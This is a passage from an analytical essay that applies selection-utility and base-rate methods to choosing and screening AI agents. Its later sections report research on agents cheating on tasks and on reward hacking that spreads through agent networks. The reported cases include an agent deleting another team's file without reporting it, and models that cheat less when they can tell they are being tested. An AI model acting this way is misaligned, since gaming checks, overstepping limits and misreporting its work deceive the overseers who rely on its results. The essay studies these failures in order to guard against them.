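r² × 0.45 + (1 − r²),

in units of SDy squared, where 0.45 is the variance of the best of five scores. For r = 0.30 this is 0.95, so the standard deviation is 0.97, or 9.7 percentage points. A model chosen at random would have a standard deviation of 10 points, so testing leaves the risk almost unchanged.

The expected gain of 0.35 standard deviations is small by comparison. The chosen model beats the average candidate only about 64% of the time and is the best of the five a little under a third of the time, compared with one time in five by chance. In 95% of cases, its yearly result falls between $78,000 worse and $113,000 better than an average model's. The $17,400 is a fair estimate of the measure's expected value, but this organisation's actual result will probably be far from it.

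Other organisations' choices may not spread the risk either. If a hundred organisations use the same published game scores to choose among the same five models, they will all choose the same one and be exposed to any flaw in it that the games missed. Employers that share a hiring test, by contrast, still hire different people.

Dividing the work equally between the two top-scoring models reduces the expected gain from $17,400 to $12,400, but it also reduces the risk, lowering the standard deviation from 9.7 points to 6.9. The organisation can also compare the two models on the same kind of work and move jobs to the better one.

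If the organisation can see at once whether a job succeeded, it hardly needs the games. It could give each of the five models 200 of the year's first jobs, then give the rest to whichever completed the most. A model's completion rate over 200 jobs would correlate about 0.94 with its long-run rate. Getting only average performance on the first 1,000 jobs would cost almost nothing, and the expected gain over the year would be about $54,400. A test before deployment matters more when failures take a long time to discover, or when the organisation can't risk giving a bad model even a few real jobs.

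### Half an hour of games against a realistic trial

Games appeal to buyers because they are quick to run. Kumar and colleagues compared their six games with having teams of models write scientific reports. One sweep of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, and one team run took 10.4. The games are faster because the players in a round can all answer at the same time from nearly the same prompt, whereas the members of a report team have to wait for one another's work.

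Kumar and colleagues describe the games as 67 times faster and as using 38 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write). But a team run takes 10.4 minutes and a sweep takes 1.5, so a sweep is about 7 times faster. A stable score also takes about 20 sweeps, or half an hour, which they say is about as long as three team runs. The relevant comparison for a buyer is therefore between a game score and three real jobs.

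In the invented example, the validity of a trial made up of real jobs follows from the sampling error. Let m be the number of jobs each model does in the trial, drawn at random from the work it would do in deployment. The true completion rates have a variance of 0.10², or 0.01. With an average rate of one half, chance adds about 0.24 ÷ m to the variance of the observed rates. The correlation between a model's trial result and its true rate is then

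r = √[0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.24/m)] = √[m ÷ (m + 24)].

With three jobs per model, r is 0.33. Ties are common in such a short trial, and the organisation has to break them at random, but the expected gain is still about $18,500. That is slightly more than the gain from using the games, which takes the same half-hour of computing. If the games' true validity were 0.2, two jobs per model would be enough to produce a larger gain than the games.

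The result depends on how much the models differ. If the standard deviation between models were 5 points instead of 10, chance would affect the results of a short trial much more, and a trial would need about ten jobs per model to reach r = 0.30. The games would then have the advantage over a short trial, provided that their validity stayed as high among such similar models.

The trial needs about 43 jobs per model to reach r = 0.80. The expected gain is then $46,500 a year, $29,100 more than the games provide. At 10.4 minutes each, the 43 jobs take about seven and a half hours per model, 15 times as long as the games. Computing for all 215 jobs would cost only about $30, since a typical team run in the study cost 14 cents.

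People's time is likely to cost far more, because somebody has to prepare each job and judge whether it was done properly. The organisation should keep adding jobs until the next one would cost more than it is worth. The table compares the options if checking costs $100 a job, leaving out computing and the time it takes to run the games.

| Method | r | Expected gain | Cost of checking | Gain after checking |
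|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games only | 0.30 | $17,400 | $0 | $17,400 |
| 20 jobs per model | 0.67 | $39,200 | $10,000 | $29,200 |
| 43 jobs per model | 0.80 | $46,500 | $21,500 | $25,000 |

The shorter trial is the best of the three, although its validity is lower than the longer one's. The games are the better choice only if checking costs close to $300 a job, and few organisations would spend that much to check a job whose failure costs $5.

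All of this assumes the trial jobs resemble the real work. A trial on last year's jobs, or on tidied-up versions of them, will have lower validity than the formula gives, however many jobs it includes. Developers are in a better position than most buyers because they have their own records. For example, OpenAI ran a simulation of its GPT-6 Astra model using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and found that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

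A cheap measure can still help decide which models to try out. Suppose the organisation has 40 models to choose from but can afford to run the 43 trial jobs on only five of them. If it picks the five at random, the expected gain is $46,500, as before. If it picks the five with the highest game scores, the gain rises to about $68,000. The games add more than $20,000 because they apply to 40 candidates instead of five. They add very little after the trial, when combining the game scores with the trial results for the final five would raise r from 0.80 to 0.81 at most, worth about $450 a year.

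In practice the buyer would draw up the shortlist from benchmarks and reputation, so the improvement from games would be smaller. But if a score for each model were published, no buyer would have to run the games, whereas a trial on one organisation's own jobs is much less useful to other organisations.

### Measuring SDy from differences between models

A buyer can give every AI model on a shortlist the same sample of jobs and compare the results. Employers could not give a hundred programmers the same year's work, so they had to ask supervisors what a good programmer was worth. *Continuous and monetary utility* calls direct estimation from observed monetary outcomes the most defensible basis for SDy. To estimate SDy this way for AI models, the buyer finds the standard deviation of their failure rates on the sample and multiplies it by the number of jobs per year and the cost of a failure.

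The observed standard deviation includes chance variation, so the buyer should first subtract the average sampling variance from the observed variance. In the example, 43 jobs per model would produce observed rates with a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, although the true rates have a standard deviation of 10. Using 12.5 would overstate every gain by a quarter.

Public test results can give a rough idea of how widely models differ. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

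Cheating and failing to cooperate are different behaviors. Gray Swan's test looks for agents that fool the scoring system, defeat the purpose of a task while meeting its stated goal, or cross a boundary they should respect. A model could share generously in a public goods game and still tamper with a scorer when working alone, or keep every token for itself in the game and never cheat at work. Sometimes the two behaviors overlap. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. But the cheating rates don't measure differences in teamwork, and they are no evidence that any game predicts cheating or cooperation.

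The cheating rates do show how much SDy depends on which models the buyer is considering. Gray Swan's summary and Faisal's report together give 12 of the 20 rates, including the highest and lowest, and these 12 have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs, the standard deviation falls to 13 points. The six lowest rates are all at or below 4.1%, and their standard deviation is less than 2 points.

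If each instance of cheating cost $5 over 100,000 jobs, and a measure with r = 0.30 predicted it, the three spreads would give these results for a shortlist of five:

| Models considered | Standard deviation between models | SDy | Expected gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 21 points | $105,000 | $36,600 |
| Without the two highest | 13 points | $65,000 | $22,700 |
| The six lowest | under 2 points | under $10,000 | under $3,500 |

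A buyer who has already narrowed the choice to the six best models therefore gains little from another measure of modest validity. The small differences among them may also be partly chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The dollar figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real workload. Gray Swan chose scenarios that give agents a chance to cheat, and many ordinary jobs offer none. If every model cheated a tenth as often in deployment, SDy would be a tenth as large.

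Instructions also change the spread. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased cheating in four models. A buyer should therefore measure SDy under the instructions it will use in deployment, and try better instructions before paying for better model selection. The drop of 24.5 points is more than three times what selecting the best of five models would achieve with r = 0.30 and a standard deviation of 21 points, though the two figures come from different tests.

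Capability scores may not reveal these differences. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined for cheating in cybersecurity tests attempted it at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suggests that the details of training matter a great deal. A separate measure of conduct could therefore tell buyers something that capability scores don't. But the criterion is hard to observe, since AISI treats its detected rates as lower bounds and found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

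### Training on the measure

If buyers begin to choose models by their game scores, developers will have a reason to train models on the games. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their framework could guide training to maximise collaborative behaviour. If this training made models collaborate better at work, every buyer would benefit, even if the scores became less useful for telling models apart. But training could also teach a model to play the games well without changing how it behaves at work.

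Suppose each developer's training adds a different amount to its model's score, unrelated to the model's conduct or its original score. If these additions have a standard deviation of s, measured in standard deviations of the original scores, the validity falls to

r ÷ √(1 + s²).

With s = 1, a validity of 0.30 falls to 0.21, and the expected gain for a shortlist of five falls from $17,400 to $12,300. With s = 2, they fall to 0.13 and $7,800. Raising every score by the same amount would not change the gain, because the ranking would stay the same.

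The outcome can be worse if only some developers train on the games. Suppose one of the five adds three standard deviations to its model's score and the others add nothing. That model will come first about 95% of the time, however it behaves, and the organisation's expected gain drops to about $3,000. If the developers with the worst-behaved models train hardest, the validity can become negative, and the organisation would do better to choose at random.

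Models can also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%, so the gap between the models doubled from 23 percentage points to 46. The results are tentative and come from a single environment, but they suggest how a recognisable test could exaggerate the difference between two models. Economic games are among the easiest tests to recognise, since their rules and payoffs have been in textbooks for decades. Realistic trials can have the same problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show.

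Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The publisher of a cooperation measure could do the same, or change each game's payoffs and story between releases. Buyers would still need to check periodically whether the scores predict conduct, which is difficult with so few models. If r fell from 0.30 to 0.10, the organisation in the example would lose $11,600 of its expected yearly gain. Two studies of 41 models each, one before the drop and one after, would probably miss it, because the expected difference between their results is smaller than its standard error.

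## Screening for rare failures among army recruits and AI agents

An army wants nearly all its recruits and uses a test to keep out the few who will fail, unlike a buyer who wants the best AI model on a shortlist. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) showed how badly a respectable test can identify those few recruits.

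Their example was a psychiatric questionnaire for new soldiers, which Danielson and Clark (1954) had described in *A Personality Inventory for Induction Screening*. At one cutoff it flagged 55% of the men who could not cope with basic training (its detection rate) and 19% of the men who adjusted well (its false-alarm rate). Nobody had reported how many recruits failed in this way, so Meehl and Rosen supposed that 5% did. For 10,000 recruits, the results would be:

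| | Unfit | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 275 | 1,805 | 2,080 |
| Cleared | 225 | 7,695 | 7,920 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 275 of the 2,080 flagged men, or 13%, were unfit. The test caught more than half of the unfit men, but most of the men it flagged were fit because fit men outnumbered unfit ones 19 to 1.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse these two percentages. The mistake is easy to make because validation studies often compare groups of similar size. In a study of 100 unfit and 100 fit men, this questionnaire would flag 55 of the unfit men and 19 of the fit men, so 74% of those flagged would be unfit.

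The correction is simplest in odds. The odds of failure after a positive test equal the odds before it multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the recruits this gives 1/19 × 55/19, or 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, works through a better test, with a detection rate of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disorder in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

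### When accepting everyone makes fewer mistakes

Meehl and Rosen held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Let f be the failure rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Accepting everyone makes f mistakes per candidate. Rejecting those whom the test flags makes f(1 − d) + (1 − f)a mistakes, counting the failures it misses and the sound candidates it turns away. The test therefore makes fewer mistakes only if

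f ÷ (1 − f) > a ÷ d.

For the army questionnaire, a ÷ d is 0.35, so the failure rate would have to be above 26%. At 5%, the questionnaire makes 2,030 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and accepting everyone makes 500. (If more than 64% of recruits were unfit, rejecting everyone would make the fewest mistakes.)

A test that finds every case may still be no more accurate overall than a blanket guess. Vrieze gives figures from a 1998 study by Arbisi and Ben-Porath for the F scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. At one cutoff, the scale found every case and wrongly flagged 19% of the other people. Where 16% of people were cases, it classified 84% of people correctly, the same as calling nobody a case. Where 45% were cases, it classified 88% correctly, compared with 55% for calling nobody a case.

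Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on psychological tests "virtually never" gave base rates, so for most published tests, readers could not tell whether using the test was better than ignoring it.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad, but an army might be willing to send home several fit men to avoid training one who will break down. This objection is correct, and answering it takes only one more step.

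Let p be the chance that a particular candidate fails. Let F be the cost of admitting a candidate who fails, and G the cost of rejecting one who would have succeeded. Admitting the candidate has an expected cost of p × F, and rejecting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − p) × G. Rejection is the better choice if

p × F > (1 − p) × G, or F ÷ G > (1 − p) ÷ p.

The test flags 1,805 fit men and 275 unfit ones. Rejecting them all is worthwhile if accepting an unfit recruit harms the army more than 6.6 times as much as losing a fit one. Meehl and Rosen simply counted errors, which treats the two mistakes as equally harmful.

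F and G must measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision. Vrieze illustrates this with an umbrella. On a dry day, carrying it has a nuisance value of 20 and leaving it at home has a value of 5, so carrying it is worse by 15. On a wet day, leaving it at home has a value of 50 and carrying it has a value of 3, so leaving it is worse by 47. If the chance of rain is 30%, the expected extra nuisance is 10.5 (70% of 15) for carrying the umbrella and 14.1 (30% of 47) for leaving it at home, so it is worth carrying even though it probably won't rain.

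The weights given to the two kinds of error can matter more than the evidence. Vrieze also considers whether to hospitalise a patient whose risk of suicide is about 1%. If a missed suicide counts as 225 and a needless hospital stay as 100, the expected losses are 2.25 for sending the patient home and 99 for a hospital stay. If the weights are 1,000 and 1, the expected losses are 10 and 0.99, and hospitalisation becomes the better choice. Vrieze made up these numbers, and asks whose losses should count and how anyone would measure them. A rejected recruit, for instance, bears part of G himself, which the army may leave out.

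### A thousand AI agents

An organisation that lets AI agents into a shared system has the army's problem if most agents are sound. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 agents would fail, that a cooperation measure correlates 0.30 with their later conduct, and that the organisation rejects the lowest-scoring 20%. All three inputs are invented. The bivariate normal calculation behind the Taylor–Russell tables gives:

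| | Would fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Admitted | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 10% of the rejected agents would have failed, twice the rate in the whole pool. Rejecting them keeps out about 41% of all the agents that would have failed and lowers the failure rate among admitted agents from 5% to 3.7%.

Screening with the measure produces 210 mistakes, compared with 50 from admitting everyone. Changing the cutoff does not help, because an agent is more likely to fail than to succeed only if its score is about 5.5 standard deviations below the mean, and only about two agents in 100 million score that low. The army questionnaire had the same false-alarm rate, 19%, but a higher detection rate. A cooperation measure would need a validity of about 0.45 to match the questionnaire.

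Rejection saves money if a failure costs at least roughly nine times as much as a wrongful rejection. If turning away a sound agent wastes $1,000, a failure has to cost at least about $9,000. Many failures, such as deleting a customer's records, would easily cost that much, but a badly formatted report would not.

A common shortcut makes the measure look twice as good as it is. The online chapter *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* calculates the share of candidates who are both chosen and successful as B × S + r × √[B(1 − B) × S(1 − S)], where B is the base rate and S the selection ratio. Applied to failures among rejected agents, the formula implies that 18% of those agents would have failed and that the organisation catches 72% of failures. A failure would then need to be only 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful rejection for screening to be worthwhile. But the formula is exact only when r is the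 correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so using it with a validity coefficient repeats the error of applying the BESD to a hiring test.

The figure of nine is an average over all the rejected agents. An agent at the cutoff has only a 7% chance of failing, so rejecting it is worthwhile only if a failure costs at least about 13 times as much as a wrongful rejection. An organisation with a cost ratio of ten should therefore reject fewer than 20%. The next table gives the best cutoff for several ratios. The last column shows the saving per 1,000 agents compared with admitting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is better. Its unit is the cost of one wrongful rejection.

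| Cost of a failure ÷ cost of a wrongful rejection | Better blanket policy | Share to reject using the score | Share of failures caught | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Admit everyone | 1% | 3% | 1 |
| 10 | Admit everyone | 11% | 26% | 35 |
| 20 | Reject everyone | 43% | 68% | 231 |
| 50 | Reject everyone | 86% | 96% | 42 |

With 19 sound agents for every bad one, accepting every agent and rejecting every agent cost the same when accepting a bad agent costs 19 times as much as rejecting a sound one. The score is most valuable near that ratio, where the organisation has no strong reason to prefer either policy and a little information can change many decisions. At a ratio of five, hardly any agent scores badly enough to justify rejection. At 50, only the best-scoring 14% are safe enough to accept.

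These figures are also less reliable than those for a shortlist, because they depend on the extreme end of the bell curve. A measure could predict ordinary differences in helpfulness and still miss the unusual agent that does serious damage. This is hard to check because a validation sample of 100 agents would contain only about five failures.

### A longer test for the low scorers

In the multistage plans that Cronbach and Gleser analysed, a score can lead to further testing as well as to acceptance or rejection. *Characteristics and Screening of Unsatisfactory Psychiatric Attendants and Attendant-Applicants* recommends something similar for a hospital. The researchers gave 108 psychiatric aides a questionnaire when they were hired but did not use the scores. Two years later they found that the questionnaire would have picked out 83% of the unsatisfactory aides and 23% of the best ones.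 They advised interviewers to use it as an aid and not as "an absolute device".

Suppose the organisation has a longer test that detects 80% of the agents that would fail and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The test costs $400 per agent, a failure costs $10,000 and a wrongful rejection costs $1,000. For now, assume that the two tests make their errors independently. The table compares four policies for 1,000 agents.

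| Policy | Failures admitted | Sound agents rejected | Cost of longer tests | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 50.0 | 0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Reject the lowest-scoring 20% | 29.6 | 179.6 | $0 | $476,000 |
| Longer test for the lowest 20% | 33.7 | 9.0 | $80,000 | $426,000 |
| Longer test for everyone | 10.0 | 47.5 | $400,000 | $548,000 |

Using the score only to decide who takes the longer test saves three times as much as rejecting on the score alone. It admits four more agents that would fail but avoids wrongly rejecting about 170 sound ones. Of the agents that do badly on both tests, 65% would have failed, so rejecting them would be worthwhile even if a failure were no worse than a wrongful rejection.

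The longer test is worth giving to an agent if

d × p × F − a × (1 − p) × G

is more than the test costs, where d and a are now the longer test's detection and false-alarm rates. For the lowest-scoring 20%, it is worth about $770 per agent on average, and for the rest about $250. At $400, testing the low scorers pays and testing everyone does not. If the price fell to $200, the organisation should excuse only about the top-scoring third, for whom the longer test is worth about $115 each. Testing the other two thirds would reduce the total loss to about $319,000, compared with $348,000 for testing everyone.

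If the first test only refers agents for more testing, it can also flag more of them, because a wrong referral costs $400, compared with $1,000 for a wrong rejection, and most referred agents still get in. In this example, the total loss is lowest, at about $418,000, when the organisation refers about the lowest-scoring third.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. Vrieze warns that independent, valid tests are rare, and that correlated ones are tricky to combine because the correlation may differ between people with a disorder and people without it. A sound agent that misreads the rules of a game may also misread the instructions of the longer test. If the longer test wrongly flagged 15% rather than 5% of the sound agents referred to it, the organisation would reject 27 of them and lose $444,000. That is still less than it would lose by rejecting on the score alone.

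A second stage cannot correct the first test's misses. Thirty of the 50 failures score above the 20% cutoff, and the organisation admits them without further testing. If one failure could be catastrophic, a good score on a measure with r = 0.30 is a poor reason to excuse any agent from the longer test.

### When one agent's cheating spreads

All of these calculations value each person or AI agent separately and add up the results. That works for recruits or programmers if one person's failure has little effect on the others, but it doesn't work for AI agents if they learn from each other's misconduct.

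In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread. Agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating.

In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest work, and the other 191 were live copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat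 to 30%, or about 57 of the 191, three rounds later.

If a bad agent raises the chance of cheating from 2% to 44% for each of six neighbours, it causes about 2.5 further failures in the next round, so keeping it out prevents roughly 3.5 failures instead of one. Rejecting the lowest-scoring 20% would then be worthwhile if a failure were at least 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, rather than nine times. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect of a single neighbour, since some agents in the 44% group had several cheating neighbours, but it also ignores later rounds.

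The multiplier applies only if the neighbours would otherwise have seen no cheating. In another experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats an agent saw in its team's shared record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For GPT-4.1, the first cheater adds 77 percentage points and the next two together add eight. Keeping out one cheater would therefore prevent most of the damage if no others got in, but little of it if two others did.

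Suppose, as an extreme case, that one bad agent makes its whole team fail, and that the organisation fills teams at random from the agents it admits. Screening still lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3.7%.

| Team size | Chance of a bad agent, no screening | Chance of a bad agent, with screening | Failures prevented, added up agent by agent | Failures prevented if one agent spoils the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
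| 5 | 23% | 17% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 64% | 53% | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.3 | 0.02 |

For a team of 20, summing the benefit of screening each agent separately understates the total benefit by a factor of more than eight. For a network of 256, it greatly overstates the benefit, because the screened network will still almost certainly contain a bad agent. To have a 90% chance of admitting none, the organisation would need a failure rate of about 0.04% among admitted agents, far lower than a measure of modest validity can achieve. Dividing the agents into small teams that can't see each other's work would help more than screening.

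Vaid's networks fall somewhere between this extreme and simple addition. They don't show how much excluding one cheater helps, because every network had a planted cheater and there was none without one for comparison. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment with no planted cheater, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Excluding the planted agent might only have delayed the spread until another agent started it. The damage also depends heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem despite a planted cheater.

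Similar spread has occurred outside such experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs, in which one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. But it is hard to tell from such incidents how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents sharing exploits on a message board, but they would have been unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If the others would have cheated anyway, excluding the agent that started the board might have changed little.

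Testing agents alone also predicts their behavior less well when cheating spreads between them. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, but in 94% after it saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing it alone would have rated it fairly safe. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. Models differ in how often they cheat unprompted, but when choosing agents for a group, it may be more useful to test whether they cheat after seeing another agent's cheat accepted.

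An organisation can also act on the group. When the record included one cheater and its work was not labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and two did after two warnings. But 82% still cheated if the system had accepted the cheat before the warning. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

The warnings also affect the other side of the cost rule, the loss from rejecting a sound agent. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. A sound agent that warns others is therefore worth more than its own work, and an organisation that rejects 180 sound agents to keep out 20 bad ones may lose some that would have limited the damage.
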